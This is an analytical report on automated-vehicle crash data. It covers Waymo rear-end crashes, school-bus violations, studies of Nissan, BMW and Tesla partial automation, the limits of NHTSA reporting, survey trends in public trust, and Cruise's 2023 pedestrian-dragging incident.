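In another Austin crash that Avride reported to NHTSA (2026), a pickup failed to stop and hit one of the company's automated cars from behind as the car waited at a traffic light. Any car in that position might have been hit. An analyst who recorded only that the automated car was stationary and hit from behind would put both crashes in the same category.

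### Does unexpected driving cause rear-end crashes?

In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) analysed reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to June 2025. In 446 rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the automated car 97% of the time. Automated cars may brake in ways that other drivers don't expect, but this figure alone is not enough to establish that.

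However, that percentage would also be high if automated cars were hit about as often as other cars but rarely hit the car in front. Teoh and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by calculating crash rates per million miles for driverless Waymos and for human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways. They read the crash reports and counted the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

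| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Was hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

The Waymos were hit 13 times and hit another vehicle twice, so they were the struck vehicle in 87% of these crashes. If they had hit the car ahead as often as human drivers did, they would have done so about 22 times in the same 50 million miles, and they would have been the struck vehicle in only 37% of the crashes. Most of the imbalance therefore comes from how rarely Waymos hit other vehicles.

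Teoh and colleagues found no sign that other drivers hit Waymos more often than they hit human-driven cars. They estimated a rate 40% lower, although 13 crashes are too few to rule out equal rates. Waymos may also have spent more of their time on slow streets, where people have more time to stop. Smooth braking might prevent some rear-end crashes while unexpected stops cause others, and an average can hide these opposite effects.

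Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked more directly for the effect of abrupt braking. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit by another vehicle about eight times as often as they hit one. They were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. One might expect the driverless figure to be unusually high if these cars were provoking crashes by stopping where other cars would not, and Jang concludes that the data do not show such an effect. This is a weak test, because a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when the one behind hits it.

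Wiacek's figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. Of the driverless cars hit from behind, 78% had already stopped and only 9% were slowing down. Many of the stationary cars may have been waiting at a red light, but some, like the Waymo in Austin, may have stopped a second before being hit, for no visible reason. A better analysis would determine whether the driver behind could see why the car had stopped in each crash, and do the same for human-driven cars.

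Unexpected stopping places may matter more in sideswipes. Jang found that driverless cars were stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. According to Wiacek, about a quarter of the driverless cars hit in this way were picking up a passenger. A taxi waiting at the edge of a traffic lane may be hard to pass whether or not it has a driver.

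### More assertive driving and school buses

In 2025, Waymo began making its cars drive more assertively so that they would hold up other traffic less. A car that pulls away promptly and takes its turn at a junction should surprise the drivers behind it less often, but it might surprise a pedestrian who expects a Waymo to give way every time. Teoh and colleagues' data end in 2024, so they cannot show whether the change made crashes more or less common.

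A driverless car that stops for a school bus and then drives on too soon can be dangerous, because a child who sees it stop has good reason to think it is waiting for them. American drivers must usually stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and wait until the lights go off, because children may be crossing. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymos and that Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one Austin incident, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

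Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to correct this. It said all of them had received an update to make them slow down and stay stopped by mid-November 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after mid-November 2025.

Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The company also says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The lack of citations is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it. Nobody has shown that assertive driving caused the violations, and NHTSA is still looking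 for the causes.

### Emergency crews

Emergency crews need a car to get out of the way, and stopping may not be enough. After a shooting outside an Austin bar on 1 March 2026, a Waymo stood across the road and temporarily blocked emergency responders. Land Line's *NHTSA investigates Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature* (2026) reports that a police officer then arrived and moved it.

Human drivers also get in the way of ambulances, and one incident does not show that driverless cars do so more often. But an officer can shout or wave at a human driver, who will usually understand and back up. If the driver's seat is empty, the car has to recognise hand signals, or the officer needs either a quick way to reach the company's remote staff or permission and instructions to drive the car away.

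## How trust and supervision relate to crash rates

Independent studies have found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, while Waymo's driverless cars have crashed far less often than human drivers in the same cities. Yet American drivers increasingly trust partial automation to prevent crashes and have become more sceptical of driverless cars.

*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) reports on a yearly survey of about 2,000 people, which asked drivers how much they would trust each level of automation to make a crash less likely. Trust in Level 2 rose over the period, and trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. In 2025, 47% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a Level 2 system would malfunction, compared with 81% for Level 5.

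Drivers may be giving Level 2 credit for automatic emergency braking, which usually comes in the same cars and does prevent crashes. They also had no Level 5 car to judge, since none exists.

### BMWs and Nissans with partial automation

To find out what partial automation adds, researchers have to compare cars that have it with cars that have only the emergency aids. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, has done this with insurance claims. HLDI (2019) reported early evidence that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes. But according to Insurance-Canada.ca (2020), the sample amounted to just under 9,000 cars insured for a year, too few for a statistically significant result.

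HLDI's 2021 studies, summarised in IIHS (2024), did not confirm the early finding. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. BMWs with the same aids had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Driving Assistant Plus, BMW's Level 2 system, brought no significant further reduction.

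Insurance claims don't record the type of road, so the many claims for minor car-park collisions could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore looked at police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. She counted only crashes in which the car hit the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane, because partial automation might prevent these. She used manufacturers' records to identify each car's equipment, and adjusted for the state, the model year and the driver's age and gender.

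The table compares cars that had partial automation and the relevant emergency aids with cars that had only the aids. A ratio of 0.74 means a 26% lower crash rate. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Crash type | Motorways | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hit the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, left the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
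| BMW, left the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Nissans with the system had a crash rate about a quarter lower on motorways, but something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible. The difference was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane-centring mostly works only behind another vehicle.

Headlights may explain the gap in lane-departure crashes, which was widest in the dark. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. People who pay extra for driver assistance may also drive differently from those who don't.

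Cicchino had no separate mileage for each type of road. If ProPILOT owners drove a larger share of their miles on motorways, the study would understate the system's benefit there and overstate it on slow roads. Cicchino also knew only whether a car had the system, not whether it was on, and many owners rarely use it. In the Volvo trial around Boston, drivers had Pilot Assist on for only 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version.

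If a system halved the crash rate whenever it was on, and owners used it for 20% of their motorway miles, their overall motorway crash rate would fall by only 10%. A study with intervals this wide could easily miss that reduction, or a modest increase in crashes caused by distracted supervision. IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats, but a safety benefit remains possible even though nobody has demonstrated one.

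The possible benefit is limited in any case. Only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were of these types and happened on interstates. A system that drivers used half the time on those roads could prevent at most 3% of all crashes, including some that automatic braking would prevent anyway.

The BMWs and Nissans had early systems, and newer systems may do better. Cicchino cites a 2022 study by Leslie's group that found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise. The AAA Foundation cites other research suggesting that Level 2 systems can improve safety if drivers use them correctly. The largest published figures for systems that also drive on city streets come from Tesla.

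### How road mix can mislead

Motorways have no junctions or pedestrians, so cars crash less often per mile there than in towns. A system that people use mainly on motorways will therefore have a low crash rate even if it does not make driving safer.

Suppose every car, automated or not, has one crash per million miles on motorways and three in towns.

| Driving | Share on motorways | Crashes per million miles |
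|---|---|---|
| System on | 90% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Manual | 40% | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 |

The system doesn't change the crash rate on motorways or in towns, but it looks 45% safer when miles on both are combined. Comparing crash rates separately for each kind of road would show that the system has no effect.

Tesla's early crash figures for Autopilot were not adjusted for the amount of motorway driving. When Noah Goodall made this adjustment in 2024, crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

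### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla now publishes separate crash figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It counts a collision as major if an airbag or a similar single-use safety device deploys. Electrek reports the company's 2026 figures for FSD and the average American driver, and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports the figures for manually driven Teslas.

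| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with emergency aids | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without emergency aids | 855,000 |
| Average American driver | 660,000 |

FSD appears eight times as safe as the average driver, but only 2.4 times as safe as driving a similar Tesla manually. Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that new cars have. Koopman was reviewing Tesla's November 2025 report, which used the same method. A buyer deciding whether to use FSD needs the comparison with the same car driven manually.

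The eightfold figure also compares two different kinds of crash. Tesla counts its own crashes by airbag deployment, but for the American average it uses a federal database of crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, many of which involve no airbag deployment. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Markey and Blumenthal say Tesla could have used federal airbag figures instead (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla replies that the towing database is the closest match for severity, and that the comparison within its own fleet is the most direct.

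Tesla's *Article 39*, its evidence for European regulators, divides North American driving by type of road. Compared with manual driving in Teslas with emergency aids, major collisions with FSD on were 69% less common on main roads, 50% less common on urban collector roads and 40% less common on local streets. A preference for using FSD on motorways therefore cannot account for the whole difference in collision rates.

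But conditions vary within each type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it did not account for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it describes the results as "observational associations". If drivers switch FSD off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, manual driving includes more of the dangerous miles.

Reported crash rates may also depend on how Tesla assigns crashes. It attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA requires a report if the system was on within 30. If a driver takes over because FSD has entered a junction badly, and crashes seven seconds later, Tesla would count this as a manual crash, which lowers FSD's crash rate and raises the manual one. If FSD and manual driving would each have 100 crashes over the same distance, moving ten from FSD to manual would leave 90 against 110, and FSD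 would appear to have 18% fewer crashes. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes happen between five and 30 seconds after FSD is switched off.

Koopman also knows of several fatal crashes from which Tesla says it received no data because the damage was so severe. The missing data probably makes Tesla look better against the national average more than it makes FSD look better against manual driving, since a badly damaged Tesla may fail to send data in either mode. Koopman concluded that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

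Even a perfect comparison would measure the car and its supervising driver together, as the rate of uncaught failures, *f*(1 − *c*), does. A driver who reads that FSD is many times safer and stops watching removes the supervision that helped produce that figure. The senators raise a similar concern in their letter, that misleading safety statistics can encourage overreliance.

In its European evidence, Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes by FSD came within seven seconds after an attention warning, and it takes this as a sign that drivers were attentive. That is still nearly 13 million lane changes, and the BlueCruise investigation found that the absence of a warning is weak evidence of attention.

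In July 2026 Tesla claimed 5.2 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving in five EU countries, according to Thai (2026). The data covered 65 million kilometres. At Tesla's North American rate, that distance would produce only about eight major collisions, so a few more or fewer could greatly change the ratio for major collisions.

### What American crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automation. Tesla filed about 85% of the Level 2 reports through 2025, largely because its cars can report crashes automatically. Some other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains or sues.

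Suppose two carmakers' systems are each involved in 100 crashes. If one company learns of 90 and the other of 20, the first will appear to have four and a half times as many crashes. The number of reports therefore cannot show that Tesla's system is more dangerous than its rivals' systems.

Companies do not have to report how far their cars travel, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the reports either. NHTSA describes the scheme as an early warning of defects, not a way of ranking companies. The senators want it to collect data on mileage, fleet size and road type. They also object that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes.

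Crash reports for driverless cars often include too many minor incidents. Until the rules changed in 2025, a scrape to the car's underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash. By contrast, people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars on public roads were serious enough for a person to have reported them to the police.

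Simple comparisons of crash rates are risky. Fortune (2026) estimated that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crashed once per 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, whereas Tesla puts the average driver at one minor collision per 229,000 miles. The robotaxi count comes from federal reports, which can include trivial contacts, and all the robotaxi miles were in one city. The result is worrying, especially since Tesla employees were aboard to watch the cars, but it does not establish that the robotaxis crash four times as often as the average driver.

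### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. Teoh and colleagues examined 50 million driverless miles for IIHS and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, it had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

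The overall results agree well, but those for individual cities do not always.

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes | Waymo: crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

IIHS had little data from Austin, so its result there is weak evidence. The two columns also cover different years and kinds of crash. In San Francisco, part of the gap may come from Waymo giving more weight to the human crash rate in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This adjustment is reasonable for a taxi service, but it makes the result depend on a statistical model.

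Waymo also adjusts the human injury crash rate upward to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without this adjustment, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covered Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. According to Human Progress, it found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmarks, 92% fewer involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. Waymo's website now gives 96%, 93% and 86% for the same categories. Nearly four-fifths of the miles behind the website's figures came after the study, so there is no sign in them that the more assertive driving Waymo introduced in 2025 has caused more injuries.

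The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48%. These make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the study period, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. They also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured. But empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, which depends much less on how many people are inside.

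Both studies compare Waymo with actual human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or distracted and those in old cars. An alert, sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The results also do not apply to other companies. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but could not calculate a rate for either because it lacked their mileage.

### Public trust in driverless cars

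Most Americans remain wary despite Waymo's record. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). Most residents of Los Angeles County, where IIHS found 71% fewer Waymo crashes, also doubt that driverless car services are safe, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

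In a survey of 8,567 adults described by Batur and Pendyala in *America meets the self-driving car*, 72% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of other respondents. A good ride may well reassure people, but people who are already comfortable are also more likely to take a ride, and a survey conducted at a single time cannot separate the two effects.

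AAA has asked American drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. The survey figures appear in Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

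| Survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| Early 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

Fear of self-driving cars rose by ten points after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, and by 13 points between 2022 and 2023. Changes this large within months are more likely to reflect news coverage than changes in the crash rate, which few people could have known. Smaller changes may be noise. For example, the share of drivers who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% to 13% in 2025, but Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives a margin of error of 4.4 points.

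Surveys of trust can also reflect concerns that are unrelated to crashes and that a better crash record would not remove. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that their greatest fear was job losses.

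### How Cruise lost regulators' trust

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about six metres.

Another driver caused the first collision, but dragging the pedestrian was the Cruise car's error. Cruise made the damage worse by failing to tell officials plainly about the dragging. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, citing the safety of the cars and misrepresented safety information. An independent report found that Cruise had not been transparent enough, according to IoT World Today's *AAA Survey Finds Drivers Don't Trust Self-Driving Vehicles*. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

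AAA's surveys show no comparable collapse in trust among the public. In early 2023, before the crash, 68% of respondents were afraid of self-driving cars, and 66% were the following year. Cruise mainly lost the trust of regulators, who depend on companies to report honestly what a driverless car did. Once regulators doubted Cruise's reports, they would also have given less weight to a good crash rate calculated from them.

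### Is there a direct link between trust and crashes?

The most direct evidence linking trust to crashes comes from experiments such as Volvo's, in which every driver who hit the obstacle reported high trust afterwards. The studies of crash rates on public roads by HLDI, IIHS, Tesla and Waymo cannot show whether drivers who trust the automation crash more, because none of them measured trust. The AAA surveys measured trust but did not track which respondents crashed.

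Researchers could ask owners how much they trust their cars and then follow their crash records, but they would need a very large group. If 10,000 owners each drove 12,000 miles a year and had a major collision every 2.2 million miles, they would have about 55 major collisions in a year. If the more trusting half crashed 50% more often than the other half, they would have about 33 of those collisions and the others about 22. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.9 to 2.6, so the study could not rule out that trust made no difference.

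Near misses and sudden takeovers are far more common than crashes, so a smaller study could count those instead. It would also have to record how much each person drove with the automation on, and on which roads. Otherwise, trusting drivers might seem safer only because they used the system mostly on motorways.
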